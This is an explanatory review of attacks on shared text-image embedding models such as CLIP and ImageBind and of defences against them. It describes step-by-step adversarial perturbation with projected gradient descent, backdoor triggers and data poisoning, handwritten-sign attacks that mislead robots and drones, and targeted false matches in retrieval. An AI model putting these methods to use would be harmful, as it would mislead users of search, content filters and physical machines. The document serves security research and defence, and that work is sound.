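# Attacks on shared text-image embedding models: adversarial inputs, data poisoning and defences

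## How a shared text-image space works and where it can be attacked

A joint embedding space is a vector space in which matching images and texts lie close together. Separate encoders map images and texts into this space. Each encoder is a neural network that turns its input into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, so a program can compare an image with a text by arithmetic. A photograph of a dog should be closer to the words "a photo of a dog" than to "a photo of a truck". Image search, automatic labelling, recommendation and some image and text generators rely on this comparison, so anyone who can move a vector, or influence where training places it, can change what those systems do.

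CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, made the approach popular and is still commonly used to test attacks and defences.

### Two encoders and one loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues built CLIP using 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 query terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs per term. They then trained two networks from scratch on these pairs. The image encoder is either a convolutional network (a ResNet) or a Vision Transformer, and the text encoder is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Both encoders end in a linear projection to the same number of dimensions, and the code then scales every vector to length 1.

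Because all the vectors have the same length, they differ only in direction. The score for a picture and a text is their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product.

Contrastive training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of non-matching pairs apart. It works on a batch of N pairs at a time. Write $u_i$ for the vector of the i-th image, $v_j$ for the vector of the j-th text and $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ for their similarity. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

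$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to the true caption of image i among all N captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to the true image for caption i among all N images. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each training step compared 32,768 true pairings with more than a billion false ones. No one labelled the images for training, so the only supervision came from which texts had appeared beside which images on the web.

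The temperature τ sets how sharply the probabilities react to differences in similarity. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100 to keep training stable. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP's final temperature was 1/100, so the multiplier reached the cap.

That number matters a good deal for security. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 to one caption and 0.24 to another. Multiplied by 100 these become 28 and 24, and the probability of the first caption is

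$$\frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{24}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 0.98$$

which leaves about 2% for the second. With a multiplier of 1 the split would have been 51 to 49. In angles, the image lies 73.7 degrees from the first caption and 76.1 degrees from the second, so 2.4 degrees produce what looks like near-certainty. Now shift the image's vector a little, so that the similarities become 0.25 and 0.27. The second caption wins with 88%. The 98% described only how the two captions on offer compared with each other, and it would have been just as high if both had been poor descriptions of the picture.

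### The modality gap

Liang and colleagues found that even after such training, CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy two separate regions, and they named the separation the modality gap. On 5,000 captioned photographs, the centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart, where each vector has length 1. The vectors within each group are also close together, with an average cosine similarity of 0.47 between two arbitrary photographs and 0.51 between two arbitrary captions. If all three figures describe the same CLIP model, they imply an average similarity of about 0.15 between a photograph and an unrelated caption. A photograph that scores 0.28 against its own caption is therefore closer, by this measure, to most other photographs than to that caption. Scores between images and texts are useful for ranking, but their absolute values mean little.

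Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues traced it to the random starting weights, which confine each encoder's output to its own narrow cone, and held that the contrastive loss then preserves the distance. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, tested this by giving two encoders identical starting weights and feeding both altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At low temperatures, a gap still opened almost as soon as training began. They attribute the gap to the loss itself, because moving the two groups apart is an easy way to lower the similarity of all the false pairs at once. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other candidate causes from the literature, including mismatched training pairs, insufficient training and an information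 bias in the data.

The digit experiment is good evidence that different starting weights are not necessary for a gap, though it used a tiny network and a single kind of data. Attempts to narrow the gap after training have sometimes made the vectors less useful, but Mager and colleagues reduced it by changing the loss and improved accuracy on their classification benchmarks. For attacks, the gap's existence matters more than its cause, because genuine images lie some distance from text and the score's definition allows an artificial input to lie much nearer.

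### What people do with the vectors

Zero-shot classification labels an image by finding the closest of several text descriptions written at the time of use. The user writes one sentence per category, such as "A photo of a crane.", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The image encoder turns the image into a vector too, and the image is assigned the category whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images.

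The wording of the text affects accuracy. The word "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer" a dog or an athlete. Radford and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points by putting the category name into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." and by another 3.5 by averaging the vectors of 80 such sentences.

Retrieval uses the same comparison on a larger scale. An operator runs every picture in a collection through the image encoder once and stores the vectors. When somebody types a query, the system computes its text vector and returns the pictures whose vectors are nearest. Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, describes CLIP's classification as retrieval too, with the category descriptions as the collection being searched. Other downstream tasks, meaning other uses of the vectors, involve training. A developer can train a small classifier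 on the vectors, or feed them to an image generator or a language model as a description of what to produce.

Developers of these systems seldom train their own encoder. Training CLIP's largest Vision Transformer took 12 days on 256 graphics processors, and most developers prefer to download an encoder or rent one through an API, which takes inputs and returns vectors. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual two-stage arrangement, in which a pre-trained encoder turns the input into a vector and a separate downstream model turns the vector into an output. Developers also reuse encoders to build new ones, as with ImageBind, whose image encoder began as a copy of CLIP's. The models that Zhang and colleagues attacked include ImageBind and Amazon's commercial Titan embedding.

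### The encoders in use in 2026

Commercial models have moved away from CLIP's design, but by less than their names might lead a reader to expect. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) divides the leading industrial models into those sold only through an API (Google, Amazon and ByteDance) and those with downloadable weights (Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA). Even the companies in the second group withhold their full training data, recipes and code.

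Amazon made its commercial model, Nova Multimodal Embeddings, generally available in October 2025 for text, documents, images, video and audio (AWS, *Announcing Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings*, 2025). Google released Gemini Embedding 2 as a public preview in March 2026 for the same range of inputs (Choi and Duerig, *Gemini Embedding 2*, 2026). Voyage sells a competing model for text, images and video.

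Several recent embedding models can be downloaded. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) introduced Alibaba's encoder for text, images, scanned documents and video. Besides its commercial model, Google has an open one, a compact encoder for text, images, audio and video presented in *Read the EmbeddingGemma 2 technical report*. Mistral released Clipstral, with 1.2 billion parameters, on 30 November 2026. Xie's OpenEmbed models, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, appeared a day later with public weights, code and post-training data.

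Several of these no longer have two separate encoders. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a single transformer that starts from the weights of Google's Gemini model and processes every kind of input. The software averages the transformer's outputs and projects the result to a vector of 3,072 numbers. It can therefore produce one vector for a picture and a sentence together, which CLIP's two encoders can't. Training still uses a contrastive loss over a batch, with cosine similarity divided by a temperature, so the points of attack described below exist in the new models too. Results on CLIP from 2021 or 2023 can't establish how vulnerable the new models are at each point, so this has to be measured directly.

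### How this differs from a fixed-label classifier

Most early research on attacking image models concerned fixed-label classifiers, which choose from a set of labels decided before training. Shared text-image models differ from these classifiers in four structural ways that change what an attacker can attempt.

In a fixed-label classifier, the last layer holds one set of weights per label, and these do not change after training. In CLIP, the text encoder produces the equivalent weights from sentences the user supplies. Until someone writes those sentences, there are no categories and no boundaries between them for an attacker to push an image across. The attacker may not know which captions the user will supply, but can target any sentence, including ones the designers never considered as labels.

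A shared text-image model outputs a vector rather than a decision, so an attacker can't make the output wrong in itself, only move it somewhere misleading. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, treat this as a handicap for attackers who tamper with training data. With an ordinary classifier, these attackers can attach the false label directly, but here they can only influence an image's position in the space and hope that a later classifier misclassifies it. The same property is more of a convenience for attackers who alter inputs at the time of use, because a position is easy to target and every downstream task uses positions.

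Whoever trains an encoder also doesn't know which systems will use it. A company can test a tumour classifier on the task it was built for, but the publisher of an open encoder can't test every use, because other people may later build it into a shopping site or a content filter. An attacker doesn't need to know which systems use the encoder either, as long as they all rely on the same vectors.

Finally, the training data can be attacked, because anyone who can publish a captioned picture on a page that the scraper visits can contribute to it. People chose and checked the labels in ImageNet, at an estimated cost of several million dollars, but nobody reads 400 million scraped captions. Carlini and Terzis note that the automatic cleaning of such collections, such as removing duplicate images, is meant to reduce noise and was never intended as a security measure.

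### Changing an input: projected gradient descent

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to mislead a model. The change is usually bounded per pixel by a budget ε. Each pixel of a colour image holds three brightness values from 0 to 255, and a budget of ε = 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most four steps, a change people tend not to notice.

The standard way to find a good perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the general-purpose attack of its kind. They worked with fixed-label classifiers, where the attacker tries to increase the model's error on the true label. Against a joint embedding the attacker can aim at a text instead. Let f be the image encoder, g the text encoder, x the original image and y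 the text that the image should appear to match. The quantity to reduce is then

$$\ell(x') = 1 - \cos\big(f(x'),\, g(y)\big)$$

and the procedure runs as follows.

1. Compute g(y) once. The target stays fixed from here on.
2. Start from the original image plus random noise that stays within the budget.
3. Run the altered image x′ through the encoder and work out the gradient of ℓ with respect to the pixels. The gradient shows, for every brightness value, whether raising it would increase or decrease ℓ. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the model's weights, whereas here the weights stay as they are and the image changes.
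4. Move every brightness value by a small step α in the direction that decreases ℓ.
5. Project: wherever a value has drifted more than ε from the original, set it back to the edge of the allowed range, and keep all values between black and white.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, often for tens or hundreds of rounds, and if need be begin again from other random noise and keep the best result.

In one line, with Π for the projection and k for the round,

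$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x}\,\ell(x^{k}))\big)$$

An older shortcut, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, takes a single step of size ε and stops there.

The method is effective because an image has so many pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, has 150,528 brightness values. Changing one of them by four steps hardly moves the vector, but when the attacker uses the gradient to choose the direction of every change, all 150,528 small effects add up in the same direction. In the example above, the attacker only had to make up a difference of 0.04.

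Mądry and colleagues gave a reason to use PGD as a benchmark. When they restarted it up to 100,000 times from random points around the same image, the runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. They concluded that other gradient-based methods would probably not do much better, though they could not rule out rare, much worse inputs that every run had missed. Their evidence came from small classifiers of handwritten digits and thumbnail-sized photographs, so it may not carry over unchanged to a large joint encoder.

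Step 3 requires the encoder's parameters. An attacker who has them has white-box access, which for an open-weight model means anyone with a suitable computer. An attacker with transfer access has only a substitute model, runs PGD on it and hopes that the result also misleads the model under attack. An attacker with query access can only submit inputs and read outputs, and searches by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues also describe a hybrid that starts the queries from a perturbation made on substitutes. An embedding API makes query attacks easier because it returns the full vector, so the attacker can measure exactly how much closer each change brings the image to its target.

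### Changing the training data: poisoning and backdoors

The other way to attack the model is through its training data. Carlini and Terzis describe an attacker who adds a set of examples P to a clean training set X, so that the victim unknowingly trains on both. The resulting model should behave normally on almost all inputs, or its owner would notice and discard it.

Targeted poisoning means adding training examples so that the trained model embeds one particular input in the wrong place. The attacker picks an image, say a photograph of a dog, and publishes copies of it with captions about basketball. If the attack works, the encoder places that photograph among basketball pictures but treats other photographs of dogs normally. The attacker does not have to alter the photograph when the model is in use.

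A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that makes the model misread any input containing a set pattern, called the trigger. The attacker puts the same mark, such as a small checkerboard in one corner, on many different images and gives them all captions about the target. Because the images have little else in common, the model learns to associate the mark with those captions. The attacker can then add the trigger to any picture. This takes more effort than targeted poisoning because the attacker must act both before training and when the model is in use.

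### Threat models

A threat model states what an attacker can do and wants to achieve, and without one a claim that a model is "robust" has no clear meaning. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge, intention and method. It groups transfer and query access as "black-box", which is too coarse for encoders because an embedding API reveals so much. It also includes attempts to extract private training data, which the table below leaves out because they do not mislead the model.

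| Attack | Moment | Access needed | What the attacker can alter | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written words in the scene | Use | None to the model | Visible content of the picture | One input |
| Perturbation, white-box | Use | The encoder's parameters | Pixels, within ε | One input |
| Perturbation, transfer | Use | One or more substitute encoders | Pixels, within ε | One input |
| Perturbation, query | Use | Submitting inputs and reading outputs | Pixels, within ε | One input |
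| Hub (an item near unusually many queries) | Use | The encoder or a substitute, and a way to add items to the collection | One item in the collection | Any query |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | None to the model, only a way into its training data | A small number of image-text pairs | One input |
| Backdoor | Training, then use | The same, and later the ability to submit or place an input | Image-text pairs carrying the trigger, then the input itself | Any input with the trigger |

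Studies of these attacks report a few standard quantities. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack. As Mądry and colleagues point out, no one can be certain that a given attack has found the worst possible input, so a robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack may lower. Researchers usually look for a better attack by designing an adaptive one, which uses knowledge of the defence being tested.

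## Written words that override the picture

In March 2021, two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, its researchers reported that they could make CLIP misclassify an object by sticking a handwritten label on it. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) called this a typographic attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. HOLO's *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (2021) quotes OpenAI on a Granny Smith apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because it had a label with "iPod" written on it. The attacker doesn't need gradients or access to the model.

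### The 2021 test

The handwritten labels were only a demonstration, so the team measured success rates with printed words. They overlaid a word eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, always in the same places and font, which changed 7 to 8% of the pixels. An attack succeeded if the model's most likely category changed to the target category. Without the words, the classifier labelled 74.2% of the pictures correctly.

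The model classified 95.4% of the pictures as waste containers when the word "trash" was added, and 62.2% as great white sharks when the word was "shark". With "meow" it classified 46.5% as Siamese cats, and with a row of dollar signs it classified 36.4% as piggy banks. The most effective attack succeeded 97% of the time. Goh and colleagues picked these words because they worked, after looking for neurons sensitive to particular words and searching ImageNet's category names for short, effective ones. A word chosen at random would presumably succeed less often.

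OpenAI's researchers attribute this effect to what they call multimodal neurons. A neuron is a single unit of the network whose output rises when the input has certain content. In the last layers of CLIP's image encoder, many neurons respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to a photograph of a spider, a picture of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and dollar signs. Dollar signs written across a photograph of a dog also activate that neuron, so the later layers receive much the same signal as they would from a picture of a piggy bank.

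The team also rendered single words as images and compared the resulting vectors. The nearest neighbours of "Xbox" included "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Playstation", but also "Box" and "Lightbox", so the encoder responded to both meaning and spelling. The encoder could recognise Arabic, Chinese and Japanese scripts, but the team found no word in a non-Latin script that it connected with a meaning.

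### Why training rewards reading

The likely cause is that captions often repeat text visible in the picture. Captions of shop fronts tend to include the shop's name, and captions of book covers tend to include the title. When an image has to be matched with one of 32,768 captions, recognising a few letters is an easy way to find the right one. The contrastive loss rewards this without distinguishing a word that names an object from a word that somebody has stuck on it. This explanation is an inference from how CLIP is trained, since Goh and colleagues do not report how many captions repeat visible words.

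Training a fixed-label classifier doesn't encourage it to recognise written words as CLIP's training does. Each category is supplied as a number, so the model never receives the word "pizza" as text, and the same word in a photograph is only a pattern of strokes. Adding a fixed list of labels to CLIP after training doesn't give it the same protection. The success rates above come from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on CLIP's image features to predict a fixed set of ImageNet categories. The image encoder has already mixed the word with the object before the probe receives those features.

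### Measurements on real photographs

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of handwriting. Nine people with different phones photographed objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word written on it. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 objects and 206 words. For comparison, the team made two copies of every photograph, one with the writing painted over in the note's colour and one with the same word added digitally. They then tested which of two descriptions the encoder matched to each image, one naming the object and the other naming the word.

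Across 99 encoders, handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and digital words like the 2021 overlays lowered it by 36. For the better encoders, though, the two versions had the same outcome on about 85% of the photographs. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's CLIP models, ViT-L-14-336, fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. Guessing between the two labels would score 50%, so this encoder matched the photograph to the word on the note about two times out of three.

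In one example, a model given a picture of a clock beside a note saying "taxi" assigns 87.6% to "taxi" and 12.4% to "clock". If the model multiplies similarities by 100, as CLIP does, the image's cosine similarities to the two descriptions differ by only about 0.02.

The test always includes the attacker's word among the possible labels, which an attacker can't count on in practice. A shop that sorts pictures into shoes, bags and hats will not label anything a taxi. In image search, however, users can enter any word, so a picture with "taxi" written on it can appear in the results whenever somebody searches for taxis.

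**Training data.** Ten encoders with the same architecture but different training data had accuracies from 68.4% to 91.8% on the handwritten notes. The length of training also varied, from about 1 billion examples to 34 billion, so the data can't account for the whole range. Six of the encoders allow a fairer comparison because they drew on the same pool of image-caption pairs from the web and trained for equally long. Accuracy was 88.7% with no filtering of the pool, 91.8% when the developers kept only pairs whose captions overlapped with ImageNet's categories, and 71.2% when they kept only pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L-14 scored as good matches.

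Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that filtering training data with a vulnerable encoder passes the vulnerability on to models trained on that data. This is plausibly because such an encoder gives high scores to pictures that contain the words of their captions, so the filter keeps pairs that teach a model to read. Consistent with this, encoders trained on only 128 million examples chose the right object in 88 to 91% of the photographs with blank notes and did almost as well when the notes had words on them. This suggests that encoders learn to recognise common objects well before they learn to read.

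An encoder's number of parameters had no noticeable correlation with its loss of accuracy. Higher resolution had no consistent effect either. Raising the input from 224 to 336 pixels a side took OpenAI's ViT-L-14 from 40.1% to 33.9%, whereas SigLIP, a family of encoders with a different contrastive loss, went from 81.4% at 224 pixels to 85.7% at 512. Vision Transformers cut an image into square patches, and smaller patches generally made the attack more effective, perhaps because they preserve the shapes of letters. The evidence for this is weak because only one of the six encoders in that comparison used large patches. Larger notes also reduced accuracy more.

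**Text-generating models.** The same photographs mislead many models that pass an image encoder's output to a language model and answer in words. LLaVA, an open model of this kind, uses OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 encoder. The accuracy of its 13-billion-parameter version fell from 98.9% to 58.0%, while the 34-billion version fell only to 84.9%. GPT-4o lost 2.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.2. A larger language model usually helped, with exceptions such as the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which fell to 71.0%. A warning in the prompt not to be fooled by typographic attacks made almost no difference. Rebuilding LLaVA with an encoder that had done much better on its own did not help either.

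All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the 99 encoders is a single-transformer embedding model like Gemini Embedding 2.

### Robots, drones and vehicles

A wrong label matters more when a machine acts on it. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested a simulated household robot that identified objects partly with CLIP, a joint encoder. The robot had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place, but the attacker had put stickers with the object's name elsewhere in the home. The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%).

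The robot in this test stores a label for each object in a three-dimensional map. Once CLIP matched a sticker to the goal, the wrong label went into the map and stayed there after the sticker left the camera's view. In some episodes the robot then grasped and delivered the wrong object. The attacker did not need to optimise the stickers or control the angle from which the robot saw them.

Two features of the study limit what can be concluded from the 67.8%. First, the robot often failed without any attack, so Iranmanesh and Liu kept only the 59 of 1,199 episodes in which they could attribute the failure to a sticker. Second, they had added CLIP to the robot themselves. The standard version uses a detector that, they say, does not respond to written words. They argue that their design resembles existing robots built on CLIP, and they confirmed the weakness separately in one of these, the navigation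 system EmbCLIP.

Tests on real machines have targeted text-generating models instead. Iranmanesh and Liu describe *CHAI* (2025) as an attack that uses written signs against drones and ground vehicles steered by such models, with success rates above 87% in experiments with real robots. The attackers optimised the wording and appearance of the signs. The wrong decisions include landing on an unsafe roof and driving on through a pedestrian crossing. SceneTAP, presented by Cao and colleagues in 2025, uses a language model to choose words that suit a scene and places to put them, and it also misled models in physical settings. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) discusses both as attacks on text-generating models.

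A sign can change how a text-generating model identifies an object, as with CLIP, or the model can follow the sign's words as a command. *CHAI* studies commands, so its 87% figure can't be used to estimate how often a sign would mislead a real robot that relies on a joint encoder.

### Defence by a learned prefix

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) changes the captions and leaves both encoders unchanged. The method learns one artificial word, [DP], and inserts it before each category name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". A picture with "mouse" written on it may lie close to "a photo of a mouse" but should lie further from "a photo of a [DP] mouse".

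The artificial word is a single vector at the text encoder's input. Training adjusts only this vector, to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{defence}} + \lambda L_{\text{identity}}, \qquad \lambda = 3$$

The first term is the classification error on pictures with a wrong category name printed over them. The second measures how much the prefix changes the model's probabilities on unaltered pictures. Without the second term, average accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped from 61.6% to 55.4%.

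With both terms, the accuracy of a CLIP model from 2021 rose from 46.8% to 64.5% on three sets of photographs with real written labels, and from 34.6% to 44.2% on digitally printed words. Average clean accuracy over ten datasets fell by 0.64 points, though it fell by almost 4 on one of them, a set of textures. The same prefix also helped an object detector derived from CLIP, without further training.

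Azuma and Matsui report no test of reading ability. Their method leaves the image vectors unchanged, so an operator who wants to search for written words can omit the prefix. For the same reason, it can't protect a system that passes the image vector to a generator without comparing it with a caption.

### Defence by switching off attention heads

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) changes the image encoder instead. A Vision Transformer keeps one vector for each patch and a summary vector, from which it produces the image's final embedding. Attention heads move information between these vectors. The team trained simple classifiers on the summary vector at each layer and found that information about the object builds up gradually, while information about the written word appears abruptly in the second half of the network. At the last layer, the classifier could identify the written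 word more than 99% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, they printed words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained little text. For each head h they computed

$$T_h = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}(x)} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{h,t}(x)}$$

where $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the attention that the summary vector gives to patch t of picture x. The fraction is the share of that attention that falls on the printed word, and a few heads scored far above the rest. When the team forced a set of these heads to attend less to the patches, typographic attacks weakened, and when they forced them to attend more, the attacks grew stronger. That is good evidence that the heads transmit the word and don't merely react to it.

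The defence goes through the heads from the highest score down and switches off each one whose removal improves accuracy on attacked pictures. It stops when clean accuracy would fall by one percentage point or after ten heads in a row without benefit. This removed between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads, depending on the model, and required no retraining.

Hufe and colleagues compared the two defences on one encoder, an open ViT-L. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

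| Test pictures | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 photographs with written notes | 54.4 | 62.2 | 71.0 |
| 180 photographs with written notes | 50.6 | 82.8 | 60.6 |
| 110 photographs with written notes | 61.8 | 71.8 | 76.4 |
| ImageNet-100, unaltered | 79.8 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
| Food, unaltered | 90.5 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| Aircraft, unaltered | 36.4 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

Neither method is better on every test set. The prefix's large lead comes from a set with only eight different written words, so the result on the set of 1,000 photographs, which has 100 different words, deserves more weight.

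Dyslexify lowers accuracy much more on tasks that involve reading text in images. When the encoder had to pick the word shown in a picture from a short list, the ViT-L's accuracy dropped from 65.8% to 35.5%. Across all models and list lengths, accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points. Hufe and colleagues advise against using the altered models where reading is useful, such as in searching scanned documents, but suggest them for uses such as diagnosing skin lesions. Printed words cut one medical model's accuracy on melanoma from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify brought it back to 81.4%.

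Blurring any text that a detector finds in a picture is simpler than Dyslexify and worked better on printed words. It raised the ViT-L's accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures from 51.9% to 75.1%, compared with 72.2% for Dyslexify, and hardly changed accuracy on clean pictures. However, the detector has to process every picture, and the comparison did not include handwriting.

Dyslexify protects only the summary vector. LLaVA and similar models also take the patch vectors, so a word written in the image can still reach the language model through them.

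Hufe and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They argue that one isn't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written text against the defence. But the 2021 team found several effective words by trying out category names. An attacker could search through wordings, fonts, sizes and positions in the same way until one worked against the remaining heads. The accuracies in the table are for notes not written to defeat either defence.

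## Perturbed images that match any chosen text

In a typographic attack, anyone who looks at the picture can see the writing. An attacker with access to the encoder can instead change the pixels so slightly that the picture looks the same, while its vector moves next to that of any chosen text. Zhang and colleagues, who presented this attack at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024, use the term "adversarial illusion" for an input perturbed so that its vector lies close to that of an attacker-chosen input of another kind. They tested the attack mainly on ImageBind, which embeds text, sound, and both ordinary and thermal images, and on AudioCLIP, which embeds images, text and sound.

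### Why the attacker need not know the task

The attack is projected gradient descent with the cosine loss given earlier. In the same notation, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; 1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(y)\big)\quad\text{with every } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

Only the two encoders appear in this formula. A downstream model h receives only the vector f(x+δ), not the image. If that vector is almost the same as g(y), then h(f(x+δ)) will be almost the same as h(g(y)), unless h is very sensitive to small differences. The same perturbed image can therefore be used against every such h, including models that nobody has built yet. By contrast, a perturbation aimed at a fixed-label classifier pushes the image towards one of that classifier's labels, and the attacker has no particular reason to expect a given effect on a model with different outputs.

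An attacker can use text as the target even if the application doesn't accept text. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accessibility tool that describes photographs aloud. The attacker can write what the tool should describe and align a photograph with that text. No picture of the target needs to exist. Zhang and colleagues aligned an image of a Magritte painting of an apple with his remark "Everything we see hides another thing", an idea that would be hard to photograph.

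Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, used a different loss for the same purpose:

$$\tfrac12\,\big\lVert f(x+\delta)-g(y)\big\rVert^2$$

For vectors of length 1, this equals 1 − cos, because their squared distance is 2 − 2cos. The two attacks differ more in how they keep the change small. Zhang and colleagues limit the change to each pixel, while Salman and colleagues take small steps and measure the change afterwards.

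### How close a false match can get

In the white-box test, Zhang and colleagues paired each of 100 ImageNet pictures with a random incorrect label as the target and ran the attack for 7,500 steps. An attack succeeded if zero-shot classification assigned the picture to the target label.

| Image and text compared | ImageBind: mean cosine similarity | ImageBind: images given that label | AudioCLIP: mean cosine similarity | AudioCLIP: images given that label |
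|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image, true label | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Unaltered image, target label | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Perturbed, ε = 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Perturbed, ε = 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Perturbed, ε = 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

Changing each brightness value by at most one step out of 255 (ε = 1/255) made the average false match twice as strong as the average true one. In ImageBind, a picture's embedding lies about 73 degrees from the embedding of its own label. The perturbed picture's embedding lies 55 degrees from that of the false label at ε = 1/255 and 17 degrees at ε = 16/255.

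A false match can be much closer than a true pair because training leaves true pairs on opposite sides of the modality gap. The attack directly minimises the angle between the image and text embeddings, which moves the image across the gap into a region that photographs don't normally reach. At 16/255, false matches have a mean similarity of 0.96 (standard deviation 0.02), compared with 0.29 (standard deviation 0.05) for true pairs, so there is practically no overlap. At 1/255 the false matches vary more, so some will be weaker than a good true pair.

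In image search, a picture with a similarity of 0.96 to a query would rank ahead of every genuine result, even if better photographs were added to the collection. *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025) found a milder version of this effect in systems that retrieve images and text for a language model. Its planted entries were 31.2% more similar to the query than the genuine ones on one benchmark and 40.7% more similar on another. In one setting on the first benchmark, a planted entry ranked first for 88.8% of the queries and the genuine one for 8.8%.

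An operator could reject any image that matches a text implausibly well. That would catch the pictures in the last row of the table, but an attacker can stop optimising at a similarity of 0.3, where the match looks ordinary.

Salman and colleagues obtained similar results on ImageBind with 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens (words or parts of words). They matched pictures to all 992, in 8,000 to 40,000 steps depending on the step size. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.09 for the shortest comments and 0.03 for the longest. If their scale runs from 0 to 1, those are about 23 and 8 out of 255, so some pixels changed by more than Zhang and colleagues' usual limit of 16, although most changed much less. Salman and colleagues also altered web photographs of a stop sign, a road junction, a bridge, a building and a tunnel until ImageBind labelled all five "speed limit 70".

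### From the vector to the output

A misplaced embedding matters only if it changes the output of the models that use it. Zhang and colleagues passed perturbed images to an image generator, a text generator and a classifier for thermal images.

BindDiffusion generates a new picture from an ImageBind vector. In the tests, an ordinary ImageNet classifier labelled each generated picture. Even with unaltered input images, only 42% of the generated pictures received the correct label. With input images perturbed at 16/255, 64% of the generated pictures received the attacker's label, 92% had it among their top five labels, and none received the original label.

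The team also gave the same perturbed images directly to the ordinary classifier, which has different weights. It gave 77% of them their original label, compared with 85% before the attack, and never chose the target.

**Text generation.** PandaGPT is a language model that accepts ImageBind vectors. The team perturbed thermal images of street scenes to match "A criminal with a gun" and asked PandaGPT what was in each image. GPT-4o judged whether each answer described anything unsafe. It flagged none of the answers for unaltered images and 68% of those for perturbed ones, according to the results table (the paper's prose gives 64%). This criterion favours the attacker, since an answer could count as unsafe without mentioning a gun. PandaGPT handled ImageBind's thermal vectors badly, so the team put these images through the encoder for ordinary images.

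The thermal labelling test used ImageBind's thermal encoder to classify images as "Person" or "Street". The encoder labelled about 68% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. At ε = 1/255 the error rate rose only from 32% to 39%, but it reached 87% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues suggest that thermal images are harder to attack because they have one brightness value per pixel instead of three, which gives the attacker fewer values to change.

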